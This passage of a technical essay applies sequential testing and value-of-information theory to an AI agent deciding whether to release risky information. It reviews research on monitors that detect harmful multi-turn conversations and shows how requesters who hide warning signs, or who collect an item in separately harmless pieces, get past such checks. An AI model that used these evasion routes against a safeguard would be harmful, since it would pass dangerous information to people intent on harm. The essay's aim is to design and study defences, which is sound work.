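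Conversations rarely meet the conditions, because a person's second answer depends on the first, and a question about purpose is a different kind of evidence from an account history. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) that the 1948 proof fails when observations are dependent or follow different probabilities. The statistician Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the SPRT is still close to optimal in these cases as both error rates shrink towards zero, provided the average evidence per observation stabilizes quickly enough. That result offers little guidance for a four-message exchange with a 5% error rate. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) also notes that the two-boundary test is generally not optimal without conditional independence.

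If the agent calculates each ratio given the earlier signals, as it should to avoid double counting, the limits on the error rates still hold. It loses only the guarantee that no other test is faster.

Requesters also don't all fit the two types in the example. Suppose someone shows the warning sign 39% of the time, between the example's 20% and 60%. The running total then has almost no tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes about 18 observations on average, more than for either type it was designed for. Tartakovsky and colleagues review a variant by Gary Lorden, the 2-SPRT, that shortens the test in such intermediate cases.

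### Letting the stakes fix the boundaries

So far the error rates have been arbitrary. The work by Blackwell and colleagues replaces them with the losses from wrong actions and the cost of each observation. Let c be that cost, and let V(p) be the expected value of acting as well as possible from the current p onwards. In the notation of the release problem,

V(p) = max{ (1 − p)B − pH, 0, −c + average of V(new p) }.

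The first term is the value of releasing now, and the second is the value of withholding. The third is the value of paying for another observation and then choosing well. V appears on both sides of the equation, but the agent can find it by limiting the number of observations, solving the last stage, and working backwards. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* credits the 1949 paper with using this method before Richard Bellman developed it into dynamic programming.

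The solution is a pair of cutoffs on p. The agent releases the information below the lower cutoff, withholds it above the upper one, and looks again in between. In the running example, with c = 0.1, a tenth of the benefit to a harmless requester, the cutoffs are about 0.40% and 4.95%. The release cutoff is well below the 1% disclosure threshold because, at p = 0.51% for example, releasing is better than never releasing, but looking once more is better still. If p starts at 2%, the agent releases the information after three looks with no warning sign, but a warning sign on the first look raises p to 5.8%, and the agent withholds it.

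Doubling the cost to 0.2 narrows the range to between 0.67% and 1.71%. The starting p of 2% is now above that range, so the agent should withhold without looking. Coleman's lecture also finds that doubling the cost narrows the range, but its simulation can't confirm this because the program never uses the observations it draws. The program identifies the right answer in only 43% of trials, which is worse than guessing.

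The next table compares three rules for 10,000 requesters, of whom 200 are harmful. The SPRT figures ignore overshoot.

| Rule | Harmless people who get the information | Harmful people who get it | Observations per person | Net value if c = 0.1 | Net value if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after two clean looks | 6,272 | 32 | 1.8 | +1,312 | +2,925 |
| Cutoffs at 0.40% and 4.95% | about 7,210 | about 21 | 3.4 | about +1,780 | about +4,830 |
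| SPRT with α = 5%, β = 1% | 9,310 | 2 | 12.4 | about −3,270 | about +7,870 |

The SPRT makes the fewest mistakes of both kinds. But if each question adds 0.1 to the loss, the questions add more loss than their information prevents, and the agent would do better to refuse everybody. If each question adds only 0.01, the SPRT is the best of the three. An agent that chooses error limits of 5% and 1% because they sound strict has unknowingly assumed how much loss a question adds.

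The two approaches are closely related because, given the base rate, a cutoff on p is also a cutoff on the product of the ratios. The cutoffs of 0.40% and 4.95% correspond to products of about 0.2 and 2.6, which are much closer together than 0.0105 and 19.8. Pabbaraju and colleagues note that every SPRT is the best rule for some combination of losses and observation cost. Calculating exact boundaries from known losses and costs is difficult in general, so people often use approximations.

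### Only the release boundary is a commitment

An agent that withholds today can still release tomorrow, so the upper cutoff only marks where further evidence stops being worth its cost.

Suppose the agent sees a warning sign on its first look, puts p at 5.8%, and refuses. The next day the requester passes an outside check of their role, which uses none of the agent's resources. Passing multiplies the odds by 0.056 and lowers p to 0.34%. That is below the release cutoff, so the agent should now release.

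A refusal can be reversed, but not always easily. If someone's product has reached 19.8, their p is 29%, and passing the same check lowers it only to 2.2%, which is still too high.

This difference affects how an agent should set its error rates. α is the share of harmless people the agent turns away for now, some of whom will return with better evidence. β is the share of harmful people who get the information permanently. If refused requesters can easily come back, the agent can tolerate a higher α in exchange for a lower β or a shorter test. It should also assign some value to withholding, which the equation above sets to zero. This lowers the release cutoff further, since releasing the information gives up that value.

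When the decision is whether to report to the authorities, the upper boundary is the irreversible one, instead of the lower one. An agent reports when p is high and can't take the report back, while an agent that stays silent can usually still report later.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording the claims, evidence and verdict behind an AI agent's commitments, such as storing a memory or approving a plan. The agent may not make a lasting change without a record, and it can defer a commitment while evidence is missing. In the main example, which is invented, a flood rescue system confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, but its own checks find little support for the prediction. The system defers, requests a drone observation, and then approves a different route. Separating "not yet" from "no" in this way suits a decision where only one of the options is permanent.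 Chang and Chang have not tested the format.

### Checking after every signal

With ordinary statistical tests, an agent that recalculates after every signal and stops as soon as the result looks convincing is more likely to be misled by chance than one that tests only once. Suppose that after each of the first ten signals, an agent judges a requester harmful if a harmless person would show that many warning signs less than 5% of the time. Any single check would misjudge less than 5% of harmless requesters, but over the ten checks the agent misjudges 8.1% of them, and that share keeps rising with further checks.

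The product of likelihood ratios doesn't have this problem. When the requester is harmless, the average multiplier is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

The product therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that the probability of this money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example that the odds of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets are no better than 50/50. Similarly, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how many times the agent checks the evidence or why it stops checking.

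Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. The running product is an e-process, their name for a broader class of quantities that have the same limit. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio as the simplest building block for an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts e-processes with p-values, which require the tester to fix the sample size beforehand. The limit also applies to clearing a harmful requester by mistake. For such a requester the inverted product is a fair bet, so the chance that the original product ever falls to 0.0105 and clears them is at most 1.05%.

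The guarantee holds only if the probabilities are right. If 30% of harmless people show the warning sign instead of the assumed 20%, the average multiplier is 1.25, so the bet favors the gambler and the 5% limit no longer applies. Checking often does no harm in itself, but it can't correct a bad estimate of how harmless people behave.

Permission to stop at any time also somewhat reduces the power to detect harmful requesters. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) draws the comparison with medical trials that schedule their looks in advance, which can use a more powerful boundary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a boundary lower than 1/α, which is valuable for short conversations. If the agent in the running example will see at most four signals, it can lower the upper boundary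 from 19.8 to 13.5, which three warning signs out of four will reach. It then catches 47.5% of harmful requesters instead of 21.6%, and its false alarm rate is still only 2.7%. The agent must not keep using the 13.5 boundary if the conversation continues past four signals.

The reason for stopping doesn't matter to an agent that acts on p. Parmigiani derives this from the likelihood. The stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor under every hypothesis, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. But *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* points out, for Bayesian monitoring, that a cutoff on p doesn't by itself keep false alarms rare. With cutoffs of 0.40% and 4.95%, the agent turns away about 26% of harmless requesters. This may be the right choice when looking takes a lot of effort and H is 99 times B, but an agent that wants to promise a 5% false alarm rate has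 to check that rate separately.

### When intent changes partway through

Everything above assumes that the requester's intent stays fixed. But a person may start with an innocent question and form a harmful plan later, or someone else may take over the account. Evidence from before the change then no longer shows what the requester intends.

Suppose a requester in the running example shows no warning sign ten times in a row. The odds of harmful intent fall from 1:49 to about 1:50,000. If the intent then changes and warning signs start to appear, each one triples the odds. After five in a row, p is still low enough to release, and it rises back above 1% only at the sixth.

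In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page introduced a method for detecting such changes, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It adds up the same log likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log likelihood ratio).

The agent raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. After ten absences the total is zero, not −6.9. With an alarm level of 2.99, the log of the SPRT's upper boundary, three warning signs in a row are enough:

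| What the agent has seen | p, if intent never changes | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten absences | 0.002% | 0 |
| Then one warning sign | 0.006% | 1.10 |
| Two | 0.018% | 2.20 |
| Three | 0.054% | 3.30 (alarm) |
| Six | 1.43% | 6.59 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm soonest when the sign appears three times in a row. If the requester now shows the sign 60% of the time, the alarm takes about 7 observations on average, while p takes about 16 to get back above 1%.

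Because of the reset, harmless use earns no further credit once the total is at zero. This limits the credit a patient adversary can build up, but it also penalizes honest regular users. And because the CUSUM never clears anybody, it will eventually raise a false alarm about every requester who keeps asking. At a level of 2.99, this happens after about 100 observations on average. The SPRT gives quite different protection with the same number, because its 5% limit covers a requester's whole history.

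An agent can also use Bayes' rule in a way that allows for changes in intent. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a Bayesian framework by Albert Shiryaev that calculates the probability that a change has already occurred. If the running example includes a 0.1% chance before each observation that a harmless requester turns harmful, p can't fall much below 0.1%, however long the clean record. Two warning signs then bring it back to about 2%. The agent can compare p directly with the disclosure threshold, which it can't do with the CUSUM total. But it needs to estimate how often people's intent changes, and the result depends heavily on that estimate.

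### Detecting harmful conversations with accumulated evidence

Several researchers have tried to detect harmful conversations by combining evidence across messages. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, explains that averaging a risk score over the conversation fails because twenty equally suspicious messages have the same average as one. Corll instead combines the highest single score with measures of how persistent and how varied the warning signs are. This formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 10,066 ordinary conversations. However, the attacks and the ordinary conversations came from different datasets, so some of that accuracy may reflect differences between the datasets that are unrelated to intent.

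Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found a problem of this kind in their own results. Their first classifiers separated attacks from other conversations almost perfectly, largely because one input was the number of turns. A weaker signal remained in the early part of conversations.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM, a running total of evidence. The system runs alongside a language model, and at each turn a small network turns the model's internal activity into a risk score between 0 and 1. SafeDream converts the score to log odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to the total, which cannot fall below zero. If the total reaches the alarm level, the model refuses. If the total is high but below that level, SafeDream simulates eight harmful and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long, and raises the alarm early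 if the gap between the two groups is large enough.

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three sets of conversations, using one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each harmful conversation, they had GPT-4o write a harmless one on the same topic with a similar number of turns. This makes it harder for SafeDream to succeed by recognizing topics or counting turns. They measured how early the alarm came, in turns before the model's first harmful answer.

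SafeDream's alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the harmful answer on average, with false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately had false alarm rates of 11.5% to 23.8%, and on average they raised the alarm after the harmful answer, when it is of little use for a release. The best of the methods that retrain the model had fewer false alarms than SafeDream, between 4.2% and 5.9%, but warned only 0.31 to 0.55 turns ahead.

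Removing parts of the system on the largest dataset shows what the CUSUM contributes:

| Version | Turns of warning | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without the CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated continuations | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |

Accumulating evidence made the system slower and caused it to miss more harmful conversations, but it cut false alarms by almost half. Raising the upper boundary of an SPRT makes the same tradeoff. Whether it is worthwhile depends on B and H, which the benchmark leaves out. If the rates in the table carried over to the running example, the version without the CUSUM would be better, because missing a harmful requester is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Over 10,000 requesters, the full system would gain 9,026 units and lose 2,237, for a net 6,789, while the version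 without the CUSUM would gain 8,448 and lose 1,228, for a net 7,220.

The amount of warning also depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Yan and colleagues used three automatic graders and counted an answer as harmful when at least two flagged it. If one flag is enough, SafeDream's alarm comes 1.53 turns too late on average, though still earlier than the alarms of the other methods they compared on this measure. An agent that can't take back even a partly harmful answer should prefer the stricter one-flag definition, under which SafeDream doesn't yet give advance warning. SafeDream also needs access to the model's internal activity, and Yan and colleagues caution that it may need retraining for kinds of attack it has not seen.

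## Deciding whether to wait or ask a question first

An agent that isn't ready to release information can wait for more evidence or ask a question to get it. Both postpone the release, and the delay is useful only if what the agent learns could change its decision.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land now, later or never, when development is permanent and its consequences become clearer with time. They showed that a planner who ignores the information still to come underestimates the value of leaving the land alone, and they called the shortfall quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

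Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use a version with two periods and two possible payoffs, which carries over to a release with little change. Let D be the average cost of delaying by one period, and suppose the agent will know the requester's intent by the end of it. Then

value of releasing now = (1 − p)B − pH

value of waiting = (1 − p)B − D.

An agent that waits will release the information to every harmless requester and to no harmful one, so its only loss is from the delay.

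In the running example, two clean looks bring p down to about 0.5%. Releasing now is worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5. Waiting until the intent is known is worth 0.995 − D, where D is the loss from delay, so waiting is better if D is less than 0.495, about half the information's value to a harmless requester. An agent that only compared p with the 1% threshold would have released immediately.

Quasi-option value is the part of this that comes from learning. An agent that waited and learned nothing would end up with the larger of (1 − p)B − pH and zero, less D. Subtracting that from the value of waiting and learning gives

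quasi-option value = the smaller of pH and (1 − p)B.

Below the disclosure threshold, the value of learning the intent before deciding is pH, the expected harm it prevents. Above the threshold, the agent would otherwise refuse, so the value is (1 − p)B, the expected benefit that refusing would forgo. At p = 2%, for example, releasing now has an expected value of −1.0, refusing permanently has a value of 0, and waiting is worth 0.98 − D.

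Waiting often carries a risk that the harmless requester's need will expire. If that is the only drawback, waiting is better at p = 0.5% as long as the chance of expiry is below about 50%. At p = 0.1% there is less harm to prevent, so waiting is better only if that chance is below about 10%.

Waiting rarely reveals a person's intent completely. Suppose a day's wait lets the agent check for the warning sign just once more. At p = 0.5%, this raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.598, so the agent should wait only if the delay itself reduces the value by less than 0.098. If the day will bring no evidence, waiting only loses value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about ignorance that further study cannot resolve.

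### Why irreversibility alone does not forbid a release

Quasi-option value is never negative, but this doesn't mean an agent should always wait. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note to correct a related mistake by the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative. If p is 0.5% and a day's delay loses 0.6, quasi-option value is still 0.495, but the agent should release now.

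Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an act, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", so an irreversible act can still be worth taking. Fisher and Hanemann compare quasi-option value to a tax on development, set at the level that makes a planner who ignores future information choose correctly. An agent that has already included future information in the value of waiting should not add quasi-option value as well, because that would count the same advantage twice.

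"Quasi-option value" also has more than one meaning. If D is 0.2 in the example, quasi-option value in Fisher and Hanemann's sense is 0.495, but waiting beats releasing now by only 0.295, because 0.2 is lost to the delay. OECD uses the term for the second figure. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that quasi-option value is formally the same as option value in financial economics, which is what a firm gains from being able to postpone an investment. OECD cites a later proof that the two are related but distinct. An agent can avoid the dispute by comparing the value of waiting with the value of releasing.

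Little evidence exists about how large quasi-option value is in practice, and it comes from environmental studies. The OECD describes an estimate for forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. It was far more important in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation respondents implicitly required for giving up a year in which to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

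The Costa Rican result is a warning for an agent that has only guessed at H. In the running example at p = 0.5%, doubling H from 99 to 198 lowers the value of releasing by 0.495, exactly as much as quasi-option value does. An agent that carefully calculates the value of waiting but gets H wrong by a factor of two may be no better off for the calculation.

### When only the disclosure reveals the intent

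This section has so far assumed that evidence about intent arrives whether or not the agent releases anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Learning is dependent when the irreversible act produces the information. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell.

If the agent can learn the requester's intent only by releasing something, waiting loses D and teaches it nothing, so there is no reason to wait. Releasing may even become more worthwhile, but only if the agent can use what it learns in later decisions. Suppose that p is 2% and that the same person will ask for more items, each with the same B and H. Releasing the first item loses 1.0 on average. If that reveals the person's intent, each later item is worth 0.98 on average, since the agent will release it only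 to a harmless person. With one later item, the agent still loses 0.02 overall on average. With two, it gains 0.96, which it would miss if it refused the first item because of its expected loss.

This calculation requires the agent to see what the requester does with the information, which it seldom can. Docusearch learned something about Liam Youens from each new order he placed, but not from what he did with the information afterward. The calculation also assumes that the agent must release a whole item to learn anything. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right policy depends heavily on how much development it takes to produce the information. If the agent can learn enough from a small release, it has no reason to risk a large one.

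They also argue that independent learning is often the more realistic assumption. A planner may have to drill to find out what oil is worth, but can pay for biological research to find out what a forest is worth without cutting it down. Both cases arise in disclosure. An agent may have to release information to resolve uncertainty about B, its usefulness to harmless people, but can usually learn about a person's intent first by checking their role or account history.

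### When expected information does not favor caution

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares decision makers who start with the same beliefs but expect different amounts of information before their second choice. In the simplest case, the first choice is all or nothing, and taking the irreversible option also settles the second choice. Expecting more information therefore never makes the irreversible option more attractive. Its value stays the same because nobody can act on the new information, while the value of the flexible option may rise but cannot fall. Epstein calls this result trivial to derive, but it is the one that applies to a single release.

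The result becomes ambiguous when the choice is a matter of degree and the first decision directly affects later welfare. In one of Epstein's examples, a person spreads their wealth over three periods and will learn something about the return on savings before the second choice. Spending is irreversible. Expecting better information is a reason to save more now, so as to have more to invest if the expected return turns out to be high, but also a reason to save less, because better decisions later make the future less worrying. Which reason is stronger depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If it is constant and above 1, the saver spends more now, which is the opposite of the irreversibility effect.

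Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find a similar condition for a product that may turn out to be toxic and whose damage depends on total consumption. They show that expected scientific progress justifies using less of the product now only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence here measures how strongly a person saves in response to a riskier future. Someone who will adjust their consumption to the science later has less reason to cut back now, but will also face more risk later. Only a sufficiently prudent person gives more weight to the later risk. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must again be below 1 for the condition to hold.

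Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, show that two conditions earlier papers presented as necessary for the irreversibility effect are only sufficient, so the effect can occur without them. In simulations of the savings problem, they traced the effect's failure to an unwillingness to move benefits between periods, not to a dislike of risk.

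An agent that sums B and H over many cases has no such unwillingness, so these failures don't affect its decision about a single item. They could matter if it chooses how much to release and the harm depends on the total.

A more common difficulty is that withholding may also be irreversible. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) study polluted lakes, where failing to act may do permanent damage. A lake that loses its trout may never recover them, even after the water is clean, because another species has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann calculate how much later information would be worth after each choice. The correction favors the choice that leaves more use for that information, which in this case is acting early. The OECD notes that climate policy involves irreversible losses either way, since neither the money spent on cutting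 emissions nor the climate lost by waiting can be recovered. An agent deciding whether to warn of an attack tonight likewise faces irreversible consequences whether it discloses or withholds.

The 1986 paper also distinguishes between two kinds of planner who both update their beliefs correctly. One makes choices expecting more information to come. The other uses new information when it arrives but always chooses as if no more will come. An agent that recalculates p after every message and compares it with B/(B + H) is the second kind. It can interpret every message correctly and still release too early, because it never considers what the next message might show.

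### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the improvement it makes to the agent's expected result, before subtracting the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this old definition to AI agents that have to choose between asking a user something and acting. Let A(p) be the value of the best immediate choice, which for a release is the larger of (1 − p)B − pH and zero. Then

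value of a question = average of A(new p) over the possible answers − A(p).

The agent should ask the question if its value is greater than c, the loss from asking it. The same formula covers quasi-option value, which Fisher describes as a value of information conditional on not having committed yet. It equals the value of a question whose answer reveals the intent for certain.

At p = 2% in the running example, the best immediate choice is to refuse, so A(p) = 0. Suppose the agent can ask one question that shows whether the warning sign is present. If it is present, p rises to 5.77%. If it is absent, p falls to 1.01%, which is still above the threshold. The agent refuses either way, so the question has no value, even though the answer is evidence. To bring p below the threshold, an answer would have to multiply the odds by less than 49/99 (about 0.495), and the absence of the sign multiplies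 them by 0.5.

Now suppose the agent can ask two independent questions of this kind. Both come back clean for 64% of harmless requesters and 16% of harmful ones, and the agent then releases. The expected value is

0.98 × 0.64 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.16 × 99 = 0.6272 − 0.3168 = 0.3104.

After any other pair of answers the agent refuses and gets zero, so the two questions together are worth about 0.31. The agent needs the second question only if the first answer is clean, because a clean answer after a warning sign would leave p at about 3%. The first answer is clean for 79.2% of requesters, so the agent asks 1.792 questions on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if each question reduces the agent's payoff by less than 0.3104/1.792, or about 0.17. If the agent always asked both questions, that limit would be 0.155.

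The value of asking depends greatly on the starting p:

| Starting p | Value of one question | Value of two questions | Value of learning the intent for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 0.5% | 0.098 | 0.138 | 0.495 |
| 1% | 0.396 | 0.475 | 0.990 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.310 | 0.980 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |

Questions are worth most when p is at the threshold, where the agent is indifferent between releasing and refusing. The two weaker questions cannot change the decision at p = 0.1%, where the agent would release even after two warning signs, or at p = 5%, where it would refuse even after two clean answers. A stronger question is useful over a much wider range of p. Checking a person's role with an outside source is worth 0.783 at p = 2%, more than twice as much as the two weaker questions together.

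The last column can also be read as expected regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the one the agent would have made knowing the truth. At p = 0.5%, the agent's best choice is to release, and its expected regret is 0.005 × 99 = 0.495. At 2%, its best choice is to refuse, and its expected regret is 0.98, the benefit that harmless people miss. *Act or Clarify? (2026)* uses expected regret to model how people weigh their uncertainty against the drawbacks of asking when they decide whether to act or ask a clarifying question.

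Regret and uncertainty are different. At p = 50%, the agent is as uncertain as it can be about the requester's intent, but it can easily decide to refuse. If it asked questions whenever it was unsure, it would waste effort in that case, and it might ask nothing at p = 0.5%, where it is almost sure the requester is harmless but still risks a large loss.

### Why looking one question ahead can mislead

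Practical systems often calculate only the value of asking one question, because that is much easier than planning a series. In the running example with p = 2%, an agent that does this calculates that one question is worth nothing and refuses all 10,000 requesters. The two-question plan would have gained 1,312 units after subtracting 0.1 for each question.

The same shortcut can make an agent release too early. At p = 0.5%, one question is worth 0.098. If asking it subtracts 0.1, the agent releases immediately. A better plan is to ask, release if the answer is clean, and otherwise ask once more and release only if the second answer is clean. Of 10,000 requesters, 50 are harmful. Immediate release gives the information to all 50, while the better plan gives it to 32. After subtracting for the questions, the better plan is worth 5,182 units, compared with 5,000 for immediate release. The gain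 is smaller than in the first case, but a requester who is wrongly refused can come back, while the 18 additional harmful requesters who get the information under immediate release keep it.

If the agent's probabilities are right, looking only one question ahead may undervalue asking but can't overvalue it, because an agent that plans further could always stop after the first answer. So if the next question alone is worth more than its cost, the agent should ask it. If knowing the intent for certain would be worth less than the cost of one question, no series of questions is worthwhile, and the agent should act without asking. Between those limits, as at p = 2% with a cost of 0.1, the agent has to plan at least two questions ahead.

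### Experiments with agents that ask or act

Dong and colleagues tested one-step planning on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and predicts how the user would answer each question on a fixed list. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts when no question is worth asking.

The researchers used four tasks. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. The third task was to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and the fourth was to buy a product after the researchers had removed details from the user's request.

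The comparison methods acted immediately, asked a fixed number of questions, let the model decide for itself when to stop, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached a set level. For the fixed number and the confidence level, the researchers tried several settings and compared their own method with the best. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A sweep over question costs shows where it did worse. These are the results for Gemini on the combined animal and medical task:

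| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers chose their settings separately for each cost after seeing the results. Even so, in the bottom row, the best alternative at a cost of 0.20 was to ask nothing, which the value-of-information agent could also have done. It asked anyway and lost 0.96, probably because the model overestimated what the answers would be worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the reward was ten times as large. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the extra questions, since that shortcut leads the agent to ask too few.

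In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a related system called REVOIR. It keeps a short list of guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's reply to each possible question. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions and on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelet for someone with unstated preferences.

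On the household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of users' preferences when it had seen examples of similar users and 56.0% when it had not. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On the factual questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR when the answer ended the conversation, and one was slightly more accurate. But with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The theory predicts this because a question can reduce uncertainty without changing what the agent should do.

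The experiment also varied whether users could correct a wrong answer. When they could, REVOIR running on a small Llama model asked fewer questions and let users correct its mistakes. The total number of questions and corrections fell, which didn't happen with any other method. Asking fewer questions is sensible when users can fix a wrong answer in a moment. It would be a mistake for an agent that discloses information, because a correction doesn't take the information back. Such an agent should use the version of the calculation that treats its action as final.

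More reasoning did not reliably make a model ask more questions. When GPT-5.4-mini used a standard prompting method instead of REVOIR, it asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort levels. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to ask, instead of having them calculate it during the conversation. The models corrected health misinformation for simulated users who differed in health literacy and in how firmly they held the false belief. The reward for asking was the quality of the response at the end of the conversation, minus a penalty that grew with each question, so it accounted for more than one question ahead. However, each question in the training data was scored by the best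 continuation that followed it, which can overstate the question's value. In the running example, the best outcome after a first question is a second clean answer and a release worth 0.49, but the average over all outcomes is 0.31.

The trained models took about 3.5 to 3.8 turns, compared with 5 for a method that always asked the same number of questions. Their scores after penalties were only slightly higher, at 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the fixed method. In one of the nine combinations of dataset and model, a simple confidence rule scored higher than the trained model, at 0.74 in about two turns. In that case, the trained model also made more factual errors than the fixed method, with an error score of 0.14 against 0.01. The quality score doesn't count factual errors, so the training did not directly discourage them.

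For agents that carry out long tasks, the timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right (2026)* proposes an upper limit on what a late answer can be worth:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share already committed).

The share already committed is the part of the task that the agent can no longer redo after getting the answer. For a single release, it goes from 0 to 1 when the agent sends the information, so the two questions that were worth 0.31 before sending are worth nothing for that decision afterwards. In a longer task, the agent may pass this point without noticing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* predicts particular trouble with rules that stay invisible until someone breaks them. For example, if a file must stay inside the company but the user never mentioned it, the agent has to ask before sending the first email.

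### The assumption that the user is cooperative

The agents in Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. try to find out what the user wants and then provide it. Dong et al. score an action by how well it fits the user's true goals. Nguyen-Hien et al. go further and define the problem as a cooperative game in which the agent and the user share one reward, and the reward for reaching the user's goal is never negative. Neither setup has a term corresponding to −H. If a user wanted a stranger's address in order to hurt her, both setups would give full marks to an agent that worked out which address he meant and supplied it.

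The formula doesn't require the agent and user to share goals. An agent can replace the user's reward with the table of B and H, as the calculations above do, and calculate the value of a question in the same way. But the experiments don't show how reliable the answers would be when the user's intent is uncertain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with an inattentive simulated user, and Song and colleagues' users could be stubborn, but none of these users was trying to mislead the agent.

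Small changes in how harmful requesters answer can remove a question's value. The two questions in the running example are worth 0.31 if 60% of harmful requesters show the warning sign each time. If half of those learn to hide it, so that only 30% show it each time, 49% of harmful requesters give two clean answers, up from 16%. Releasing after two clean answers would then lose 0.34, so the agent should refuse everyone, and the questions are worth nothing.

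## Releasing information in parts

An agent that can learn nothing more about a requester's intent can still release part of the information. A broker can confirm that someone lives in New Hampshire without giving their street address, and a chatbot can explain how a type of malware spreads without writing any.

A partial release gives harmless requesters some benefit now and lets the agent withhold the more dangerous part until it knows more. It also reduces the loss from waiting. Suppose a day's delay destroys a fifth of the benefit of whatever the agent still withholds. In the running example at p = 2%, withholding the whole item for a day loses 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196. If the agent has already released three quarters of the benefit, the same delay loses 0.049.

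The danger is that pieces which do little harm separately may do a lot of harm together.

### An item in four pieces

Suppose the item in the running example, with B = 1 and H = 99, comes in four pieces. Each piece is worth 0.25 to a harmless requester. A harmful requester can do little with an incomplete set, so the first three pieces add harm of 1 each. The fourth completes the set and adds 96. The order makes no difference, because the last piece always completes the set.

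| Piece | Added benefit if harmless | Added harm if harmful | Disclosure threshold | Value at p = 2% | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | +0.225 | 0.225 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | +0.225 | 0.450 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | +0.225 | 0.675 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 96 | 0.26% | −1.675 | −1.000 |

An agent that remembers what it has already released gives out three pieces, withholds the fourth and gains 0.675 on average. An agent that instead judges each piece as if it were the first sees a harm of 1 and a threshold of 20% every time. It releases all four and loses 1.0, the same as if it had released the whole item at once.

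Both agents have the same p, but the forgetful one misjudges H because the harm a piece of information adds depends on what the requester already knows. An agent therefore has to track cumulative leakage, the total a requester has learned from all answers.

Over 10,000 requesters, giving everyone three pieces gains 6,750 units without asking any questions. Releasing the whole item after two clean looks gains only 3,104, before subtracting anything for the looks. Even for people who pass both looks, at p = 0.51%, three pieces are worth more than the whole item (0.73 versus 0.49).

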